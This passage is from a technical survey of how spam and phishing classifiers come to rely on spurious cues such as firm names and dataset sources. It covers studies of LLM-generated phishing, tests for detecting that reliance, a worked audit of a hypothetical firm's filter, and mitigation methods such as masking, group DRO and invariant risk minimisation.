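*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared about 18,000 phishing emails written by language models with about 4,000 real ones that people had reported. The generated messages were more personalised, and participants in a user study found them less suspicious. The personal details came from individuals' public social-media posts, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the models imitate a firm's internal mail.

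*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment closer to that case, with 9,000 people at one large university. Phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation were as effective when a language model wrote them as when communications professionals did. This result is evidence about what people believe and doesn't show how often a filter would have stopped the messages.

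*SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025, since revised), has the broadest recent comparison of filters. They ran five academic and five industrial detectors, without further training, on public collections of human-written and machine-written messages. They scored the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on the machine-written text. The detector that did best on human-written text fell from 0.78 to 0.53, while the only one that improved rose from 0.22 to 0.27.

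The two kinds of text came from different datasets, so Chen and colleagues say this comparison can't separate the effect of machine authorship from the effect of changing datasets. Two of their other tests are better controlled. In one, they compared three ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages and found that the method significantly changed what the detectors caught. In the other, they kept the instructions the same and changed only the language model that wrote the messages. On one model's output, the detector that had done best on human-written text caught 7.4% of the phishing, while another caught 87.8%. So a detector's success against one model's writing is a poor guide to its success against another's.

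Phishing that only one of the two leading detectors caught was less likely to sound urgent or mention logins and accounts than phishing that both caught. A message with fewer of these warning signs would get fewer points towards spam, so it would need less of the organisation's vocabulary to get past a filter that also treated that vocabulary as a sign of legitimacy. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

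They also found that in human-written mail, certain combinations of persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority together with scarcity, were more common in phishing than in legitimate messages. In machine-written mail this difference mostly disappeared, because the legitimate messages had also become more persuasive, often by a larger amount than the phishing. A detector that relies on persuasive wording could therefore flag emails that honest people have polished with a language model.

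A more encouraging result comes from *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), where a detector trained only on older phishing and legitimate mail reached an F1 of 91% on 333 targeted phishing emails written by language models. Chen and colleagues attribute this kind of transfer to the detector's features, which capture signs of manipulation instead of particular wording. The test set is small, and an F1 score doesn't show how many honest first-time senders the detector would block.

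The 99.3% accuracy that Eze and Shamir (2024) report in *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks* should be read with more caution. Their classifier sorted emails into four classes: 865 phishing emails from one text generator, ordinary mail from Enron, an archive of Nigerian scams, and Ling-Spam. Each class came from a different source, so source and label were confounded. Nearly half of a sample of the generated emails asked the reader to update or verify an account, which would have made that class easy to recognise by topic as well.

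### Evidence that wording cannot supply

Graham proposed giving each user a separate filter to defend against attacks on trusted words. Lowd and Meek used shared filters in their Hotmail experiments because they had too few labelled messages per user to train personal ones, so their results don't refute this defence.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a related proposal to trust a word only if an attacker is unlikely to guess that it belongs to the recipient's vocabulary. Common words would become neutral. A firm's name would deserve little trust, and the name of an unannounced project would deserve more. But an attacker who has hijacked an employee's mailbox can read the project's name there. Honest people writing to the firm for the first time are also less likely to know words that are hard to guess, so trusting those words helps them less.

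Sender authentication provides evidence that doesn't depend on an email's wording. Two common methods are SPF, which lets a domain's owner list the servers allowed to send its mail, and DKIM, which adds a cryptographic signature. Mail that a forger sends from an outside server using Harlow's exact address should normally fail these checks. The checks don't stop an attacker who registers a similar-looking domain and sets up authentication for it. Mail from a hijacked account also passes, because it comes from the firm's systems. Ho and colleagues used a pass as one sign that a phishing email had come from a compromised account and not from an outsider.

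Links are useful for detecting phishing because most attackers need the recipient to click on one. Of the 1,902 lateral phishing emails, all but 40 contained a malicious link. The other 40 contained a fake payment request or a harmful attachment, so checking links would have missed them.

Ho and colleagues built a detector for messages with malicious links that also considers how many people receive a message. It caught 87.3% of the known attacks and raised fewer than four false alarms per million employee-sent emails. The earlier system, based on timing, metadata and writing style, would raise at least 10,000 per million. But the new detector benefits from a habit that attackers could change. In the training data, 95% of the hijacked accounts had sent phishing to at least 25 people. A hijacker who writes to one colleague in the accounts department would be much harder to catch.

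Reputation, the record of what a sender or network has sent before, is also harder to fake than wording. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Email Spam Detection Through Network Characteristics*, Ouyang, Ray and colleagues studied more than 1.4 million messages that one research institute received between 2009 and 2011. They combined blacklists of known spam sources with features of the network connection, such as the sender's location and the share of earlier mail from the same network that had been spam. These features improved accuracy, but less than earlier research had suggested, and major network events could sharply change how much spam they caught. The researchers still assumed a filter would have to read the content of the remaining messages.

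Reputation also does little to help a sender who has none. When a message came from a network missing from the training data, the system gave it the average spam share of all known networks. Spam outnumbered ham in 23 of the 24 months, so that average was probably high. An honest person writing from an unfamiliar network would then start with a poor score, even if the filter used none of the words in her message.

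## How can reliance on such tokens be detected?

Researchers call a token that gives away the label an artefact. A corpus can contain an artefact that the classifier does not use. The less demanding tests only look for artefacts in the data. Showing that a particular classifier relies on one requires changing the classifier's input or training data and measuring the effect on its decisions.

### Reading the largest weights

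A developer can sort a filter's tokens by log-odds weight and read the top of the list. For a neural network, attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a decision. If a colleague's name or a telephone code ranks near the top, the classifier probably uses it, and someone who knows how the texts were collected can often explain why.

The list can also look clean when the classifier does rely on such tokens. Regularisation may spread the weight of a signature over several tokens so that none stands out, and a house style consists of ordinary words that nobody would suspect. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) points out that attributions approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, so they are wrong wherever the two behave differently. Reading individual messages is no substitute, because an artefact shows up only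 across many examples.

One can make a similar list from the corpus alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log( P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) )

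They first added 100 to every count to keep rare words from dominating the top of the list. At Harlow, the hypothetical firm, this gives "harlow" adjusted counts of 700 in ham and 100 in spam, while the name of the intern who signed three emails gets 103 and 100 and ranks much lower. As with the z-statistic, a high value describes the corpus and does not show whether the classifier relies on the word.

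### Predicting the source

A classifier can favour a source only if it can recognise text from that source. A developer can test how recognisable the sources are by training a second classifier to predict where each text came from.

The method comes from image recognition. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, took 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets and trained a linear classifier to name the dataset. It named the correct dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Some datasets had more street scenes and others more single objects, so the classifier could have been using the subject of the picture. They therefore repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and accuracy was still 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

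Larger and more varied datasets did not solve the problem. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a neural network on a million images from each of three large web collections. It identified the correct collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, they drew several datasets at random from a single one. The network could then only memorise which image belonged to which dataset, and this became harder as they added images.

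Researchers have since applied source prediction to many kinds of data. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists brain scans, licence plates, and sets of questions and answers about pictures. Fomin applied the method to text, using his collection of prompts. He found the datasets easy to tell apart, but this did not show that shortcuts caused his detector's errors.

Harlow should run the test on ham only, because a classifier that sees both classes could identify the source partly by recognising spam. To do this, Harlow would need ham from another firm, such as the bank Osterley. The score will almost certainly be high, since the two firms have different names, staff and business. A high score would show only that a shortcut is available. A score near 50% would be more informative, provided the source classifier is at least as powerful as the filter.

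### Training on part of the input

Another test removes the evidence that should determine the label. If a classifier still does well on what remains, the corpus contains a shortcut feature. In the ISOT news corpus, for example, the subject field alone was enough to predict the label.

Most research on this test concerns natural language inference, the task behind MultiNLI. A classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. The label should therefore be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone.

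Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more genres, it scored 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network on ten datasets, also without the premises. It beat this baseline on six of them and reached 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system scored 80.6%.

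The words that gave away the label came from how the crowd workers wrote. "Nobody" and "no" signalled contradiction, because adding a negation is a quick way to contradict a caption. So did "sleeping", which is incompatible with nearly any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" were strong signs of entailment, and the example in the workers' instructions had used "animals" and "outdoors". The shared instructions introduced their vocabulary into the data, much as an employer's vocabulary enters its employees' writing.

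*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models also contain artefacts. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the main signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the SNLI hypotheses.

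The equivalent test for a spam filter is to train a classifier on only the date or only the signature block. The result is harder to interpret than in SNLI, because parts of an email can be legitimate evidence of whether it is spam. SpamBayes's developers found that headers alone are enough for a very good classifier, and presumably some of that success comes from legitimate evidence. But high accuracy from the year in the "Date" header almost certainly comes from how somebody collected the mail.

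A corpus can contain shortcuts even if a model that sees only part of each input scores poorly. Feng and colleagues made a version of SNLI with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Code A with code B meant entailment, for example, and A with F meant contradiction. Neither sentence alone predicted the label, but the pair of codes always did. They found a milder case in the real corpus. Their hypothesis-only model was right 70.1% of the time, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, correcting about 15% of the model's errors. With "camera" as the extra word, the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because people in the training captions smile at cameras.

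### Does the classifier use what it could use?

Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether full systems, which read both sentences, rely on the artefacts. They divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on artefacts. That is plausible, but the easy examples may also be easier for a system that reads both sentences properly. As they acknowledge, some of these examples contain real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

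Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They chose examples likely to contain artefacts and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. The hypothesis stayed the same, so a model that looked only at the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. They tested the language model RoBERTa, trained on the unedited corpus, on 300 edited SNLI examples, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. It was right between 76% and 90% of the time for five of the changes, but only 42% of the time for changes from neutral to entailment.

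RoBERTa therefore used the premise in most cases, as Srikanth and Rudinger conclude. But it averaged about 73% over the six changes, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, so the title of their paper slightly overstates the result. They describe a high partial-input score as a warning sign that a model might be ignoring the context, which seems right.

### Deleting and swapping names

The simplest test of a trained filter is to delete the suspect tokens from some messages and run the filter on them again. If Harlow's ham is blocked without the firm's name, the filter probably depended on the name. If nothing changes, the street and the telephone code may have kept the score the same. Deleting the tokens from the training data and retraining, as Verma did with ISOT, instead measures how well the rest of the corpus can replace them.

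Deletion can also leave a text unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may change its decision because the text is odd. Replacing the deleted part with something natural avoids this. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced the premise with one from a random other example. The two sentences were then unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer.

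On MultiNLI, twelve models changed between 46.9% and 81.8% of these answers. In the remaining cases, they kept an answer that the new premise did not support. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the models changed at least 97.6% of their answers when the passage changed. One model had scored 98.5% on SQuAD2.0 after training on the questions alone, so the dataset contained a shortcut, but the models trained on the full input mostly did not rely on it.

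More worryingly, the language model GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its MultiNLI answers with no examples in the prompt but only 62.0% with nine labelled examples, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test improved. GPT-3 is an old model, but the result supports the suspicion that a firm could bring its shortcut back by putting examples of its own mail into a prompt.

A model can pass this test and still use a shortcut. For example, a model that predicts "entailment" whenever two sentences share enough words would correctly change its answer for random pairs, because they seldom share many. The test also depends on the random pairs being unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand for each dataset. "Neutral" was right for all 50 in MultiNLI but for only 70% in SNLI, where so many captions mention a man or a woman that two random ones can appear to contradict each other, so they left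 SNLI out.

Replacing one organisation's name with another's in an email doesn't change the correct label, so a changed decision suggests that the filter relies on the name. If the stranger asking about a job offer had mentioned Harlow, changing the name to one the original filter has never seen would raise her message's spam probability from 0.06 to 0.97. The developer should swap everything on the list at once, including staff names, the address and the telephone code, because any one left unchanged can hide the effect of changing the others. The developer should also record the scores as well as the decisions, since the spam probability of a message with no suspicious words may rise a lot and the message still get through. For comparison, the developer can swap words that shouldn't matter, such as one weekday for another. The test covers only the items on the list, so it will miss reliance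 on a house style.

### Letting a language model find the suspects

UNMASK, the method Ravuru and Srivastava used, draws up the list of candidate surface patterns automatically. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels, proposes surface patterns, and writes each one as a short program that checks whether a text has it. From a sample of 5,000 MultiNLI examples, it produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172. The method then keeps only patterns whose association with a label also appears in a separate part of the data. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the causal test on the ten best of these and found that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

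For that test, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern but should keep the correct label, and a second language model checks the edit. The experimenters then measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. They count the pattern as exploited if the average fall exceeds a threshold of 3 percentage points and is statistically significant. Four of the ten patterns show how little the strength of an association reveals about its use. The odds ratio here is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent:

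| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples | Change in probability, points | Exploited by |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | both |
| "Is", "was" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
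| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a model does not always exploit a strong association, but the evidence is weak. The average fall of 7.4 points is well over the threshold, so the pattern presumably failed because the fall was not statistically significant, and with a pattern this rare there may have been too few examples to tell. RoBERTa's apparent failure to exploit three patterns that BERT used is better evidence, because the effects were below the threshold in all three training runs.

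The method's results on toxic online comments are closer to the case of an organisation's name. Both models relied on all ten patterns, several of which were names of religious or ethnic groups. Removing such names lowered BERT's estimate that a comment was toxic by 43 to 52 points in one training run. But the largest fall, 66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which are fair evidence of toxicity, so a person still has to judge whether a classifier should depend on the words the method identifies.

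In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label and 6 had not. One edit often removes several patterns, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them. Each pattern has to fit in a short program, so the method would probably find "the message contains 'harlow'" but miss a firm's tone of voice.

### Training with and without the artefact

The most direct way to test whether an artefact influences training is to train one model on data that contains it and another on the same data without it. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, did this with GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, code and science. Developers use it for reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a language model for correct answers. The correct option in each question is a passage from a real document, and a language model wrote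 all the wrong ones. An option's source therefore always reveals whether it is correct, and a model could learn to pick the real text without working out the answer.

Xin first trained a classifier to separate real from generated options using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Its AUC was 0.562 over 315,499 options, barely above chance. For code it was 0.416. In the ten code questions examined, each wrong answer was the correct code with one small change, such as "<" in place of ">", so the options were almost identical on the surface, which explains the low AUC. But the five statistics do not capture which words occur, so a classifier trained on the full text might have separated the options much better.

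For the training comparison, Xin made a second version of the data in which a language model had rewritten every option, correct and incorrect alike. In code questions it changed only names, comments and layout, since a freer rewrite might have repaired the deliberate error. Two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, trained on the original and rewritten versions, with 1,000 questions per subject each. Both then answered 900 new questions in three forms:

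| Training data | Original questions | All options rewritten | One wrong option left unrewritten | Difference between the last two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Rewritten | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

A model that had learned the shortcut should lose more accuracy than one that hadn't when one option keeps its original surface. The model trained on the original data lost slightly less than the other model, so Xin found no sign that the artefact had increased reliance on a shortcut.

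This doesn't show that such an artefact is harmless. With four options, guessing would score 0.25, and both models did worse than that on the rewritten questions, so they had barely learned the task, with or without a shortcut. The two differences are about five questions apart out of 900. Xin acknowledges that 60 training steps and one run per version can rule out only a shortcut that is easy to learn. The test also has a flaw, because the unrewritten wrong option was itself machine-written and a model that prefers human text may not be drawn to it. The design is still worth copying with a longer training run and a wrong option taken from a real document.

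### Holding out each source in turn

If a corpus has several sources, a developer can test on each one in turn after training on the others, as Fomin did with his datasets of prompts. This comes closest to measuring how well the classifier will do at an organisation it hasn't seen.

Torralba and Efros ran a version of this in which they trained on one image dataset and tested on five others. Classifiers trained to find pictures of cars averaged 53.4 on their own dataset and 27.5 on the others. That gap also reflects how difficult each test set is. A classifier trained to find people in one dataset even did better on the others than on its own, because some of the others were easy. It is safer to compare classifiers on the same test set. When tested on cars in the Caltech-101 dataset, the classifier trained on that dataset scored 96.9, while those trained on other datasets averaged 39.4.

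They also tested how much performance depends on the pictures that do not show the object. When they kept each dataset's own cars and people but took the other pictures from all six datasets, performance fell by about 20% on three of them. Ham has a similar role in a spam corpus. It is the filter's only evidence of what non-spam looks like, and it often comes from one firm.

A fall in accuracy on a new source doesn't prove that the filter relied on dataset-specific tokens, because the kinds of mail or the definition of spam may also differ. A source that contains only ham can be used to measure false positives but not missed spam. Holding out one source at a time won't expose an artefact that all the sources share. For instance, if every firm's ham were older than all the spam, a filter that relied on the date would pass every test.

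### An audit of Harlow's filter

Suppose Harlow wants to sell its original filter. It collects 500 newer ham messages of its own and, with permission, 500 from each of three other firms, including Osterley. The results below are invented.

Harlow starts by counting the training messages by source and label. No source supplies both classes, so the filter's accuracy on held-out data doesn't show how well it would work at other firms. Harlow then trains a classifier on only the date and the number of "Received" lines. If its accuracy were near 50%, the audit could continue. Accuracy of 97% would mean that the classes can be separated without the message text, and Harlow would have to remove those fields and rebuild the filter before testing anything else.

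Next, someone who knows the firm reads the 200 largest weights and lists the names, addresses and jargon among them. To check whether the list is complete, Harlow trains a classifier to tell its own ham from Osterley's. The classifier is 98% accurate, and it still reaches 91% after Harlow deletes the listed tokens from both firms' mail. The list therefore misses much of what identifies Harlow's mail, although the filter may not use those missing features.

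Harlow now replaces every listed name in its 500 new ham messages with an invented one. The number of messages the filter blocks rises from 5 to 65, whereas swapping weekdays instead blocks only one more. This justifies concluding that the filter relies on the names. Harlow can't yet call them a shortcut, because that depends on how the filter performs elsewhere.

At Osterley, the filter blocks 70 of 500 ham messages, or 14%. To rule out that a bank's mail simply looks like spam, Harlow retrains the filter with half of Osterley's messages and tests both versions on the other half. The original blocks 35 of the 250 and the retrained one blocks 5. Most of the errors were therefore avoidable. Harlow repeats the test at the other two firms and reads the results together with those of the swap:

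| Ham blocked after the swap | Ham blocked at other firms | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Many more | Many | The names are a shortcut, and the filter is not ready to sell. |
| Hardly any more | Many | The filter relies on something not on the list, or the other firms' mail is different in kind. Harlow should look for further patterns and swap whole signatures and greetings. |
| Many more | Few | The filter relies on the names at Harlow, but these firms' mail gets through without them. Harlow could sell it to similar firms after checking that its name doesn't let spam through. |
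| Hardly any more | Few | The audit found no shortcut that matters at firms like these three. |

A good result is only reliable if the test includes enough messages. Even if the filter blocked none of 300 ham messages from a firm, its true error rate on that firm's ham could still be as high as 1%.

If Harlow decides to keep the filter for its own mail, the result of the swap is no reason to withdraw it. The firm should measure the error rate for first-time writers separately, and test the filter on 500 spam messages that reached its mailboxes, with and without Harlow's signature added. If the filter blocks 480 without the signature and 150 with it, a spammer can get past it by copying the signature from any Harlow email, and the filter needs changing even if only Harlow uses it.

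## What reduces the reliance, and what does it cost?

Harlow's original corpus contains no spam from the firm's own mailboxes and no ham from anyone else's. None of its messages contradicts the rule that mail mentioning Harlow is legitimate, so the most direct remedy is to collect messages that do.

### Changing the mail in the corpus

If the ham and the spam come from the same mailboxes, recognising the source no longer helps a filter predict the label. In the earlier example, this meant that "harlow" divided the odds of spam by about 6 instead of 601. TREC's organisers imitated this arrangement in 2005 by altering outside spam to look as if it had reached Enron. Using the firm's own spam requires someone to go through its mail and label it. The resulting filter works better for Harlow but isn't portable, because the remaining factor of 6 is correct only where people write to Harlow.

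A filter meant to work across organisations needs ham from many of them. Suppose twenty firms supply 50 ham messages each, each firm's name occurs in 30 of its own messages, and the spam still comes from elsewhere. "Harlow" now divides the odds of spam by 31. If the other weights stay the same, a message with "free", "click", "offer" and the firm's name has a spam probability of 0.92, up from 0.38. In a Bernoulli filter, the absence of the name now multiplies the odds of spam by only 1.03, compared with 2.5 before. This should help honest people at other firms.

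But all the business mail in this corpus is still ham. If a message carries the three tokens in Harlow's signature, naive Bayes divides the odds of spam by 31³, or about 30,000, and lets it through. Spam from the same twenty firms would correct this.

Adding firms does little if one of them supplies most of the legitimate email, so developers may also cap each source's share. Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026) did this in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, where they trained DistilBERT to classify emails as legitimate, spam or phishing. They capped shares to stop any one corpus's vocabulary from dominating training, but a cap does not change which labels a source supplies. Two of their collections contain only phishing or scams, so a classifier that recognises either one can still infer the label.

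They also paired difficult phishing messages with nearly identical legitimate ones. Pairing breaks the link between a token and a class. If each of the 600 ham messages with Harlow's name had a fraudulent counterpart that kept the name, and the classes stayed equal in size, "harlow" would occur equally often in both and have a weight of zero. Ravuru and Srivastava cite an early use of such pairs by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), who had people write them.

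Training on pairs of messages, in which a small edit reverses the label, suits phishing better than spam. Changing the bank details in an invoice can make it fraudulent, but editing a message's wording doesn't change whether it was sent indiscriminately. The pairs also discard evidence that is valid within the organisation, where its name should divide the odds that a message is illegitimate by 6. If one person or language model writes all the edited versions, patterns in that writing may become a new shortcut.

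In the phishing project, recall on 369 held-out messages from real phishing collections rose from 0.8% to 87.3%. The drawbacks were small: the share of legitimate test mail that the classifier flagged rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, and F1 averaged over the three classes fell from 0.987 to 0.979. But Ismail and colleagues changed several things at once, including moving about 85% of those same phishing collections into the training data. The old version had apparently not been trained on any of them. Much of the gain may have come from this change, and no experiment separates its effect from that of the caps and pairs.

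### Masking names, numbers and headers

Masking keeps the same messages but deletes the suspicious tokens or replaces them with a placeholder. The placeholder has to be the same in both classes. If Harlow replaces its own name with "COMPANY" but masks nothing in the spam, "company" gets the weight that "harlow" had. If it replaces every firm's name, and 300 of the spam messages mention some bank or shop, the placeholder divides the odds of spam by only about 2.

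The newsgroup experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues measures this trade-off best. Cleaning the posts by hand raised accuracy on web pages by about twice as many points as it lowered accuracy on held-out posts. Masking can also remove good evidence along with the bad. Ismail and colleagues strip web and email addresses from their classifier's input so that it has to learn from the wording. Its remaining errors are mostly understated business messages that only the link or the sender would have exposed. They found that catching more of these from the text alone lowered precision on legitimate mail by an equal amount, so they leave such messages to separate components that check links and senders.

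Hiding the year in the "Date" header loses almost nothing, but hiding all the headers, as Peters did, also removes the evidence of a forged sender.

Masking fails when the writing style also reveals the source, because style consists of many weak clues. Suppose Harlow's staff favour sixty ordinary words, each of which divides the odds of spam by 1.1. Together they divide the odds by about 300, half the effect of the firm's name, yet nobody would put any of them on a list of words to mask. This is why Verma could delete a thousand words from the ISOT news corpus and still get a high score.

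Another method, LEACE, masks a feature inside the model by removing the directions in the network's internal representation that carry it. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests with BERT, this lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, by about 15 points without making the model more robust. Joshi and colleagues had seen a similar loss when they erased a feature that the task needs.

### Telling the classifier the source

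Instead of hiding the source, a developer can supply it as an extra input during training, so that the words don't have to stand in for it. To classify a new text, the model then averages its predictions over all the possible sources:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Backdoor adjustment averages a classifier's predictions for a text over the possible sources, weighting each source by its share of the training data. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, using 4,405 medical notes from two collections. The task was to find notes that mention drug abuse, which made up 41.1% of one collection and 19.8% of the other. They trained logistic regression on samples in which these rates were 50% and 20%, then varied the rates in the test data.

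When the second collection had a larger share of the positive notes than in training, the adjusted model did better than the unadjusted one. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, was 0.02 to 0.04 higher with word features and up to 0.06 higher with a neural representation of the text. When the original difference between the collections became even larger, the adjusted model did worse by 0.01 to 0.02. This is expected, because a shortcut helps more when the correlation it relies on gets stronger.

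Both of Ding and colleagues' collections contained both labels. In Harlow's original corpus, the source input alone would predict every label, so the words would add no further information about the label.

### Protecting the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group of exceptions has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

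minimise over θ: max over g of R_g(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and R_g is the average training loss, a measure of error, in group g. Harlow could form four groups from the label and whether a message contains the firm's name. Its original corpus has 400 ham messages without the name, and group DRO would stop training from neglecting them. It has no spam with the name, and no objective can learn from an empty group.

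*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) found that training to minimise the highest loss among groups fails when simply applied to a large network. Such a network can fit every training example, so the loss is near zero in every group and there is little left to minimise. A stronger penalty on large weights, or stopping training early, raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

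Last-layer retraining is cheaper. The developer trains a network in the usual way, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits that layer again on held-out data with equal numbers from each group:

minimise over w: the average over groups of the loss of w · φ(x)

φ(x) is the frozen network's representation of the text, and w is the new set of last-layer weights. The method assumes that the network has already learned the content and merely gives the shortcut too much weight at the end.

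In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, although some researchers had reported gains without better balance. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in each stage. On these results, Harlow would gain nothing by holding back more of the same mail and fitting the last layer to it. On MultiNLI, no version of the method beat ordinary training.

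These methods require different amounts of information about the groups. According to *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, while balanced last-layer retraining needs them only for the validation data. Other methods guess the groups. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) uses one on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where mentions of religious or ethnic groups are a misleading cue. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.1% to 79.5%, but average accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.2%. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), group DRO reached 69.0% on the worst group and 89.9% on average on the same collection, but the comparison is rough because researchers define its groups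 differently.

### One rule for every source

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires a label for the source of each text, but the shortcut itself doesn't have to be identified. It looks for a single rule that is optimal in every source, or "environment". Suppose the source cue is right 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. Its best log-odds weight is 4.60 in the first and 1.39 in the second, so no single weight is best in both. A content cue that is right 90% of the time in both has a best weight of 2.20 in each, so the rule can keep it.

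The usual version adds a penalty to the loss in each environment:

minimise: the sum over environments e of [R_e + λ × (slope of R_e)²]

R_e is the average loss in environment e. The slope measures how fast that loss would change if one multiplied all the model's scores by a number slightly above or below 1. The slope is zero when the scores are neither too confident nor too cautious for that environment. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

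The penalised classifiers that Grunenwald and colleagues trained on book reviews, news and film plots used IRM. They created shortcuts in three ways: by inserting words that depend on the label, by letting a hidden factor influence both the label and the inserted words, and by selecting texts in which an existing feature agreed with the label. Selection is closest to what Harlow did when it took its spam from elsewhere. The feature agreed with the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other, and in none of the texts in the reversed test:

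| Texts | Ordinary training, similar data | IRM, similar data | Ordinary training, shortcut reversed | IRM, shortcut reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Book reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| News articles | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Film plots | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

They also tested a shortcut that occurs naturally, the association between gender and profession in 397,000 short biographies. The classifier had to tell two professions apart, such as physician and nurse. Gender matched the stereotype in 99% of the biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Over ten pairs of professions, accuracy averaged 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for pairs with similar descriptions, where the content is less help in telling the professions apart.

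Reliance on actors' names in film reviews was harder to reduce. With a strong penalty (λ = 100), accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. With λ = 10, the accuracy lost to misleading names fell only from 18.6 points to 14.6, while overall test accuracy rose slightly. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that names a language model already associates with a certain kind of film are harder to separate from the content.

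In all these experiments, the shortcut was designed to vary between environments. When the environments were identical, IRM became ordinary training. Even when the sources differ, an organisation's name may go unpenalised. Suppose the two environments are Harlow's mail and Osterley's, and "harlow" never occurs in spam or in Osterley's mail. A rule that subtracts a large amount from the spam score when "harlow" appears, and otherwise does nothing, is almost perfectly confident and always right in Harlow's mail and has no effect in Osterley's, so the slope that IRM penalises is close to zero in both. This rule wouldn't harm Osterley's honest correspondents, because it doesn't count the name's absence against them, but a spammer could still exploit it by including the name. The penalty would not lower the name's weight unless the training data included some spam containing it.

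### Training on what the shortcut leaves over

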